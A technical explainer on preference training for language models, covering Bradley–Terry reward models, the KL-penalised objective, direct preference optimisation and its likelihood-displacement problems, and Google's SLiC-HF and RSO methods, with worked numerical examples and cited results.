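# Training a language model on reward-model scores or directly on preference pairs

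## Preference data, reward models and the two ways to use them

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the answers that people choose when they compare several. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text of all kinds, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate written answers to prompts. Researchers call a language model in training a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible completion. Preference training starts from the supervised policy, which is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

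Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two completions, and a label showing which completion a judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking the latest sources. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer, but the pair doesn't record why, so we can't tell whether the extra advice helped or merely did no harm. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title, points out that both completions in a pair can be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the less wrong one.

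### Who compares, and why they do not rate

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a numerical reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that reward with the choices of a human overseer, who picked the better of two short stretches of an agent's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, using labellers from the data company Scale AI who chose among four completions at a time. Most later projects used two. Today the judges are mostly paid contractors, though some companies also ask their ordinary users to choose between two answers, and many projects use another language model as the judge.

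A rating from one to five gives each completion its own score, but raters use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ones and fives ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. A model that learns to predict such scores has to fit the raters' habits as well as the quality of the answers. Xiao and Zhu (2026) raise this objection to training on absolute scores in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. In a comparison, the same person judges both completions, so a tendency to score harshly or generously largely cancels out.

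Measurements support this, although none of those below come from people judging chatbot answers. The aesthetic study found that annotators agreed more when they compared than when they rated. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing image captions was faster and more consistent than rating them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two language models judge six candidate answers in each of 300 situations. The judges' assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers directly and at 0.36 when they scored each answer separately. Ratings are still useful where consistent annotations are cheap and plentiful, as Xiao and Zhu acknowledge.

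Comparisons are noisy too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose dataset of Reddit summaries much later work reuses, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs, where coin-flipping would give 50%. If all pairs were equally hard, a single label would match the majority view about 83% of the time. But difficulty varies. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs from the same line of summarisation work, one that split its annotators 11 to 11 and one on which they were unanimous. A dataset with one binary label per pair does not record this difference. Some labelling interfaces let annotators rate how strong their preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training.

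### From pairs to scores

A reward model converts a pile of pairs into a score for any completion. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each completion y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a preference depends only on the reward gap, the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

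The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Because gaps add up, if judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

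To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Write y_w for the preferred completion in a pair and y_l for the other. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training lowers its average over the dataset. When the reward model puts the preferred completion ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13. When it puts that completion behind by 2, the loss is 2.13, so training works hardest on the pairs that the model orders wrongly. The network itself is usually a language model with one addition, a layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the completion and returns a single number. If only that layer learns, the procedure is a logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, as Liu, Shi and Sun note; in practice the whole network learns. The result is an explicit reward model, a separate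 object that can score completions no person has ever seen.

A reward model can learn graded scores from yes-or-no labels. When one pair has many votes, a 73–27 split fits a score gap of about 1, and an even split fits a gap of 0. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so the grading has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. If judges nearly always choose the accurate summary over the inaccurate one but divide evenly on tone, the model can learn a large gap for accuracy and a small one for tone. How accurate those sizes are has to be tested, as does the assumption that one score can represent everyone. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace back to Bentham the assumption that all preferences can be expressed as numbers, and observe that a reward model combines the choices of many crowdworkers into a single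 function.

Another variant, the pairwise ranking model, takes both completions together and outputs the probability that the first is better. It doesn't score completions individually, but a developer can get a score for each one by comparing them all with the same fixed baseline.

### Scores have no fixed zero

Preference pairs determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every completion for one prompt leaves the gaps between the scores unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the loss don't change either. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because judges only compare completions for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ by some f(x) that depends only on the prompt.

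A cooking answer that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 3, because it may only be the better of two poor answers to the cooking question. Developers often shift the scores to average zero over the dataset, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range but adds no information about absolute quality.

### The objective that both procedures share

Given a reward, the obvious aim is a policy whose completions score as high as possible. Pursued without limit, that aim leads the policy to completions unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores may be badly wrong. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

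maximise, over policies π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of completions sampled from π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under a reference policy π_ref, normally the supervised policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

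This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π_opt multiplies each completion's probability under the supervised policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all completions, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because substituting its formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) for each prompt. Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_opt.

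Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, with invented probabilities and scores. The last three columns give the optimal policy at different values of β.

| Completion | Supervised policy | Score | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the column in the table. B is the most probable completion although C has the highest score, because C started with a low probability. A policy that always answered C would have a score of 2 and a KL penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The optimal policy has an average score of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77 when calculated from unrounded values. As β approaches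 zero, the probability of C approaches 1, and as β grows without limit, the optimal policy approaches the starting policy. Adding 10 to all three scores multiplies every product and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change and the missing zero point doesn't matter here either.

The formula also works in reverse, giving scores from a policy. For the optimal policy at β = 1, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C, which are the original scores minus a constant of 0.77. The same calculation gives scores for any policy, and this quantity is called the implicit reward. In principle, an optimal policy and a reward function are two ways of writing the same thing. Computing the policy from the reward is easy with three completions but infeasible with all possible texts, because Z requires a sum over every one of them. Developers therefore have to approximate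 the optimal policy by training.

The symbols in these formulas vary from paper to paper, most confusingly β. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use it for something unrelated to the KL penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, whose method goes by the abbreviation RSO, split it into two separate settings. The meanings from here on are these:

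| Symbol | Meaning | In other notations |
|---|---|---|
| β | Strength of the KL penalty | τ in the statistical survey |
| γ | Multiplier on the log-ratio of policy to reference, inside a loss on pairs | β in the work of Rafailov and colleagues, who set the two equal; elsewhere in reinforcement learning, γ discounts future rewards |
| δ | Margin by which a loss asks y_w to beat y_l in log-probability | both β and δ in SLiC-HF; 1/γ in RSO |
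| λ | Weight of an added imitation term, which SLiC-HF uses in place of the KL penalty | |
| y_w, y_l | Preferred and other completion | y⁺ and y⁻ in SLiC-HF; y_c and y_r in Lambert's textbook |

The split between β and γ matters in practice. Direct preference optimisation uses a single value for both, whereas RSO sets β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05 by default.

### Two procedures

Direct training has two steps:

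1. Collect preference pairs from human judges.
2. Fit the policy to those pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, does so by putting the implicit reward in the place of r in the reward-model loss.

Training on reward-model labels has five:

1. Collect preference pairs from human judges.
2. Fit an explicit reward model to those pairs.
3. Sample new completions from the supervised policy, or from a later version of the policy.
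4. Score or rank the new completions with the reward model.
5. Train the policy on the result. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses the scores themselves, while SLiC-HF and RSO build new preference pairs and fit the policy to those.

Neither procedure uses new human judgements after step 1, so any advantage the longer one has must come from how it uses the same judgements.

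### Three differences

One difference between the two methods is where the completions come from. In direct training, the policy learns from the completions that the judges saw, which often come from other models. Strictly, completions are on-policy only if they are sampled from the newest version of the policy, so each update needs fresh samples. Completions from other models or earlier versions are off-policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for completions from the current family of models. The distinction is a matter of degree, because samples from the supervised policy are on-policy at the first update and gradually become off-policy as training proceeds.

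The labels also come from different sources. A person chose the better completion in the original pair, and people's judgments are inconsistent. A reward model labels the new completions, and it repeats its errors in the same direction.

A preference pair records which completion won, while a reward model also gives the margin between their scores. PPO uses this margin. A method that ranks completions by score and keeps only the winner and loser discards it, which leaves a binary label even though a reward model supplied the scores.

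Developers can change these one at a time. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO using pairs sampled from the reference policy and labelled by people, but add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets.

| Design | Completions from | Labels from | Size of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Often other models | People | Not available |
| DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it | Supervised policy | People | Not available |
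| Sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF, by Zhao and colleagues | Supervised policy | Reward or ranking model | Discarded after ranking |
| PPO | Policy in training | Reward model | Used |

An experiment that compares DPO on a public dataset with PPO changes three factors at once. If PPO performs better, the cause could be fresher completions, a more consistent judge or the extra information in the score margins. The headline result doesn't show how much each contributed.

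## Training the policy directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy with the loss that normally trains a reward model. The derivation shows why this is possible even though nobody can compute the sum Z(x).

### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

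The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second contains Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two completions for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

In the earlier example with three completions, the constant 0.77 drops out in this way, and C leads B by 1 on either scale.

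Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a judge prefers y_w. The optimal policy is unknown, so the policy in training, π, takes its place, and the loss for one pair becomes

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality. Any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can express can also be expressed by the implicit reward of some policy. Among equivalent reward functions, the substitution selects the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

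The program in Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* is short. It adds up the log-probabilities of each completion's tokens under the policy and under the reference, takes the differences, multiplies by β and applies the log-sigmoid.

### What one training step does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

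Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket pushes the log-probability of the preferred completion up and that of the other completion down, with equal force. The sigmoid in front weights the pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair that the policy orders correctly with an implicit reward gap of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and one that it orders wrongly by the same gap has a weight of 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

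β also determines how far the policy has to move before a pair loses its influence. At β = 0.1, an implicit gap of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. That is less extreme than it sounds, since log-probabilities add up over tokens. For two completions of 50 tokens each, an average rise of 0.2 per token in one and an equal fall in the other is enough.

### The hinge loss and the support vector machine

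SLiC, which came before DPO, uses a different function of the same pair:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_target | x)

Here y_target is an answer from the supervised data, and the last term rewards the policy for continuing to imitate it. The first term, a hinge loss, is zero once the preferred completion leads by the margin δ. Below the margin, the loss has the same slope for every pair, however badly the policy orders it.

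Liu and colleagues treat both losses as ways to train a classifier that predicts which completion the judge preferred. DPO is then a logistic regression whose input is the difference between the two log-ratios, with a fixed slope γ and no intercept. SLiC is almost a support vector machine, the standard classifier built on the hinge loss. It differs through its imitation term, and it compares raw log-probabilities where DPO compares ratios to the supervised policy. Putting the ratios into the hinge gives DPO's exact counterpart:

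loss = max(0, 1 − γ[log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

At the default γ of 0.05 used by Liu and colleagues, the hinge loss stops widening the gap between the log-ratios once it reaches 20, whereas the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks but never reaches zero. Liu and colleagues dropped the imitation term from their experiments because it did not significantly improve the results. Either loss can use pairs labelled by humans or by a reward model, although Zhao and colleagues found that completion lengths were unstable when they used SLiC directly on human pairs.

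### What direct training saves and what it keeps

PPO usually uses four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and it samples no text during training. Lambert writes that computing the reference's log-probabilities once, before training, halves peak memory compared with running both models together.

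Direct training also uses the judge's original labels, so no second model can add errors to them. However, nothing averages out the judge's mistakes before they reach the policy. Direct training still assumes that a single score can explain the judge's choices. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO avoids relying on a reward model to generalise to new completions but still replaces pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards.

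DPO did well in its first tests, by Rafailov and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO, each at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and later comparisons with better-tuned PPO matter more for choosing between the two methods today.

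### Both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the supervised policy gives the preferred completion a probability of 0.30 and the other completion 0.10. Training could move them to 0.60 and 0.02, or to 0.03 and 0.001. In both cases the preferred completion becomes thirty times as likely as the other, so the loss is identical. In the second case, 97% of the probability is on completions that no judge compared.

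During training, the average log-probability of the preferred completions can fall even as the loss goes down. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the probability moves to equally good completions and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and repeated this ten times with different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over the runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was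 benign because the probability shifted to variants such as "yes". Since training on a single prompt produced the effect, conflicts between training examples are not necessary to cause it.

In a more serious case, Razin and colleagues found that DPO training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model being trained, used a judge model to mark refusals as preferable, and broke ties with a reward model. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Sampling fresh answers from the model therefore does not by itself prevent displacement.

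Harm on this scale isn't typical. DPO has improved instruction following in many models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. The risk is greater where few completions are acceptable, as in mathematics and reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance in these areas. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data too, so it isn't limited to the training pairs.

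### Why they fall

Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between the two completions. A language model gives each token a vector and scores the token by that vector's inner product with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the other token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction cancels what they share, which may include whatever marks them as negative. The remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

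For longer completions, they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred completion and H_l the sum over the other:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score for a preference pair predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred completion during training. Researchers tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES rankings. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall, and on the lowest-scoring pairs the preferred completions became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

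A second mechanism comes from pushing down the dispreferred completion. Lowering one output's probability in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely output therefore gains the most probability, and less likely ones can lose some. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it grows as the dispreferred completion becomes less likely, as happens late in DPO training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports measurements on programming tasks that fit this account. Across 500 training examples with several variants of each answer, the average log-probability of every type of answer fell while the probability concentrated on the model's most confident output.

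Some decline in the probability of preferred completions may be unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) describes an argument from later work by Rafailov and co-authors that, for completions sampled from the reference, the average of log(π / π_ref) equals minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. This is exact for an average over all the reference's samples, but it applies to the preferred completions alone only to the extent that the reference was fitted to them, which is common practice. The argument also does not establish where the lost probability goes.

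*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies the KL penalty as one cause of the fall in probability of collected completions. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible completion or only those in the dataset. Under the narrower penalty, moving probability to unseen completions is not penalized. If some unseen completion scores at least as high as those in the pair, the best policy reduces each collected completion to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. This result describes ideal solutions rather than the path that training takes, but it shows that the loss does not enforce the intended penalty over all completions.

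### Repairs for displacement

The most common fix adds an imitation term, −λ log π(y_w | x), which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred completion. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping the original loss and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but refusals fell again beyond that, so this method requires discarding most of the dataset.

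*Rethinking DPO* (2025) compares several losses on a toy problem. Under plain DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected completions went to zero. DPOP, which penalises a fall in the preferred completion's probability, kept that probability level but did not raise it. DPO with the imitation term raised it, as did BDPO, the paper's own method. In language models, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an imitation term largely suppressed the decline, but the paper has no run without the term for comparison. The term does not guarantee success in general, since *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO fails with or without it.

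Pipano and colleagues replace the penalty instead. Their loss, SquaredPO, gives each completion its own β, equal to the usual β divided by π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If a completion's probability halves, its β doubles, which counteracts further decline. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred completions that became less likely in the first epoch kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred completions still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

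### One label gives the gap no finite target

When many judges compare the same two completions, their votes determine a finite gap. With one vote, the recorded preference is 100% to 0%, and the loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. A reward model trained with this loss has the same problem, but the policy then trains against its finite scores under a separate KL penalty. In DPO, β only rescales the gap, so if the gap can grow without limit, no value of β limits how far the policy can move.

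Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this argument for identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its objective maximises the probability that the policy's completion beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. DPO's objective in effect puts the log-odds of winning in place of the probability. Log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1, whereas the probability itself stops at 1. The IPO loss for a pair is

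loss = [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β)]²

It penalises differences above the target 1/(2β) as well as below it. With repeated votes, the two losses lead to different targets. For β = 0.1, the best-fitting differences between log-ratios are these:

| Share of judges who prefer the first completion | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
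| 98% | 39 | 4.8 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5 |

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the concern that removing the learned reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so the policy can become deterministic. The evidence in the original IPO work is synthetic. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that IPO avoided overfitting in a small bandit problem, a choice among a few fixed options, where DPO was prone to it.

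Pipano and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from each language model trained in the four-epoch runs described above with those from the starting model. They also tested χPO, the method from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. It adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
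|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Repeated training on the same labels made the DPO-trained model much worse than the model it started from. But no method improved the starting model by much, and the comparison used a very weak penalty (β = 0.01) on one model and one dataset. After a single epoch, DPO and SquaredPO scored nearly the same on general benchmarks, so stopping early avoids much of the damage.

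IPO's finite target does not prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, constrains the ratio between two completions' probabilities but not the individual probabilities. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they repeated their single-token experiments with IPO.

### A narrow win and a clear win carry the same label

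A single binary label does not record how close a comparison was, so DPO gives narrow and clear wins the same weight at the first step. After that, the weights depend on how the policy orders each pair, not on how strongly the judge preferred one completion. Training may therefore separate two nearly equal answers as strongly as it separates a correct answer from a false one.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce measurements from earlier work on a method called β-DPO, which adjusts β during training. The win rates show that pairs with small and large reward gaps need different settings:

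| Pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large reward gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

A developer who uses a single β on a mixed dataset has to compromise. Fan and colleagues explain the pattern by how β affects the gradient. A larger β strengthens the correction of wrongly ordered pairs and reduces the influence of pairs the policy already separates well, and the best balance depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

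They also tested SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, with a required margin. Lowering the margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on small-gap pairs from 3.2% to 49.5%, but slightly reduced it on large-gap pairs, from 31.5% to 30.2%. This contrast is partly due to the settings. They used β = 2 for small gaps and β = 10 for large ones, so a margin of 6 required a difference of 3 per token for small gaps and 0.6 for large ones.

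One proposed loss divides the difference between the two completions' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. This cancels β and keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the developer sets the target from the spread of gaps before training. In the reported experiments, the preferred completion's reward rose and the other's fell, whereas both fell under AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant. The same target still applies to the whole dataset, so the method adapts to the typical gap but doesn't recover the strength of any individual preference. Losses that use a separate reward gap for each pair usually get it from a reward model.

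Papers proposing DPO variants often report that they substantially outperform existing methods, as Fan and colleagues do for ξ-DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a broader test by Li (2026), in which none of 20 variants outperformed plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons. This correction can hide small gains, and a general benchmark can miss specific failures such as lost refusals. Still, the result supports Lambert's view that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

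## Labelling samples from the supervised policy with a reward model

In 2023, two overlapping teams at Google, Zhao and colleagues (SLiC-HF) and Liu and colleagues (RSO), compared training directly on existing preference pairs with training on new pairs sampled from the supervised policy and labelled by a model. They used the same losses on both kinds of pairs, so the loss can't explain the differences they found. But the completions and the labeller both changed, so the comparisons don't separate their effects.

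### How SLiC-HF builds its pairs

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They had 117,000 posts, each with a reference summary, for supervised training, and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. Their policy was T5-large, a 770-million-parameter language model from Google's T5 family. They used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to produce the labels, because smaller ones did not train reliably for that role.

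For each post, the supervised policy writes eight summaries. Zhao and colleagues then tried two ways of labelling them.

One approach uses a reward model that labels a single summary "Good" or "Bad". The researchers trained it by marking the preferred summary in each human pair "Good" and the other "Bad", and they used the probability of "Good" as the score. This is cruder than the Bradley–Terry reward model, which learns from both completions at once, because a mediocre summary is marked "Good" if it beat a terrible one and a fine summary is marked "Bad" if it lost to a better one. After scoring the eight candidates, the researchers sampled eight pairs from them, each with a better and a worse summary.

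The other uses a pairwise ranking model, which takes two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". The candidates enter a knockout tournament. Eight summaries make four matches, the four winners make two, and the last two meet in a final. Each of the seven matches gives one training pair. The overall winner appears in three pairs, always as the preferred completion, while each first-round loser appears in only one. Three of the seven pairs compare summaries that have already won a match, so the better candidates appear more often in the training data.

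The ranking model picked the preferred summary in 73.23% of the human comparisons held out from training, and the reward model did so in 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that turning pairwise judgements into separate scores adds noise, which a method that needs only the order can avoid. Neither labeller is very accurate, but the people who labelled this dataset agreed with one another about as often.

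The policy then trains on the new pairs with the hinge loss, a margin δ of 1 and the imitation term. Zhao and colleagues tried imitating either the reference summary or the best-ranked sample, and the results differed by about a percentage point. The method can therefore work on prompts that have no reference answer.

### Win rates against the reference summaries

In the following results, the win rate is the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the reference. All three SLiC-HF rows use the reference summary in the imitation term.

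| Training | Average length in words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy, no preference training | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Imitating the summaries that people preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Imitating the best of eight, chosen by the reward model | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| Imitating the best of eight, chosen by the ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF directly on human pairs | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF on samples labelled by the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
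| SLiC-HF on samples labelled by the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The ranking model's labels seem to give the best policy, but the ranking model is also the judge. If it has a bias, such as scoring a certain phrasing too highly, the policy can learn that bias in training and score higher in the test because of it. The policy trained on the reward model's labels gives a fairer comparison, although the reward model was trained on the same human pairs as the judge. That policy did no better than direct training. On this evidence, labelling new samples improved the result by at most 3.3 percentage points, and possibly not at all.

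During direct training, however, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept growing longer. Zhao and colleagues obtained the 82.92% by using the ranking model to select the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. A developer with no reward or ranking model would need another rule for when to stop. Training on the policy's own samples converged without the summaries continually growing. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the human pairs caused the growth, because they contain other models' summaries, which may be unlike anything the policy would write.

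Human raters preferred SLiC-HF to the alternatives they saw, but they did not compare its direct and relabelled versions. For each of 100 posts, they saw four summaries: the reference, one from the supervised policy, one from a policy trained to imitate the best of eight samples, and one from SLiC-HF with the ranking model's labels. The majority chose SLiC-HF on 73% of posts, the reference on 13%, and each of the other two policies on 5%. Raters also gave SLiC-HF the highest average quality, 3.82 out of 5 against 3.32 for the runner-up, and judged it factual slightly more often than the rest.

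Zhao and colleagues also compared their policy with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from the original summarisation work. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when it used the ranking model's labels and 56% when it used the reward model's labels, though the second lead was not statistically significant. The two systems started from supervised policies of about equal quality. But SLiC-HF wrote longer summaries (an average of 36.9 words with the ranking model's labels, against 33.0 for the PPO model), and raters preferred the two systems about equally once length was held constant.

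Sampling 64 candidates per post instead of eight raised the win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41%. A policy with 11 billion parameters reached 96.10%, compared with 62.34% for the supervised policy of the same size.

### Sampling from an estimate of the optimal policy

Liu and colleagues began with a statistical objection to both human preference datasets and SLiC-HF's samples. They treat preference training as estimating the optimal policy from preference pairs, which would ideally be sampled from that policy. Human datasets come from an unknown mixture of models, and SLiC-HF's samples come from the supervised policy, which may rarely produce outputs that the optimal policy would produce often.

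This objection concerns limited data. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to any two completions wherever they came from, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states informally that DPO needs an infinite dataset covering every prompt and completion to converge to the optimal policy. A real dataset covers very few of them, so it makes sense to choose pairs of completions that the finished policy is likely to produce.

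The sum Z(x) makes it infeasible to sample from the optimal policy directly, so samples are obtained by rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. It draws samples from the supervised policy, which is easier to sample from, and discards some of them so that the rest follow the optimal policy's distribution.

To score each draw, Liu and colleagues had their pairwise ranking model compare it with a fixed baseline, a random sample from the supervised policy, and set

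r(x, y) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the ranking model's probability that y beats the baseline.

To turn draws from π_ref into draws from π_opt, rejection sampling keeps y with probability

π_opt(y | x) / (M · π_ref(y | x))

where M is the smallest number that stops this ratio from exceeding 1 for any y. The formula for the optimal policy gives π_opt / π_ref = exp(r / β) / Z(x). This is largest for the completion with the highest score, r_max, so M = exp(r_max / β) / Z(x). Dividing one by the other removes Z(x):

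acceptance probability = exp((r(x, y) − r_max) / β)

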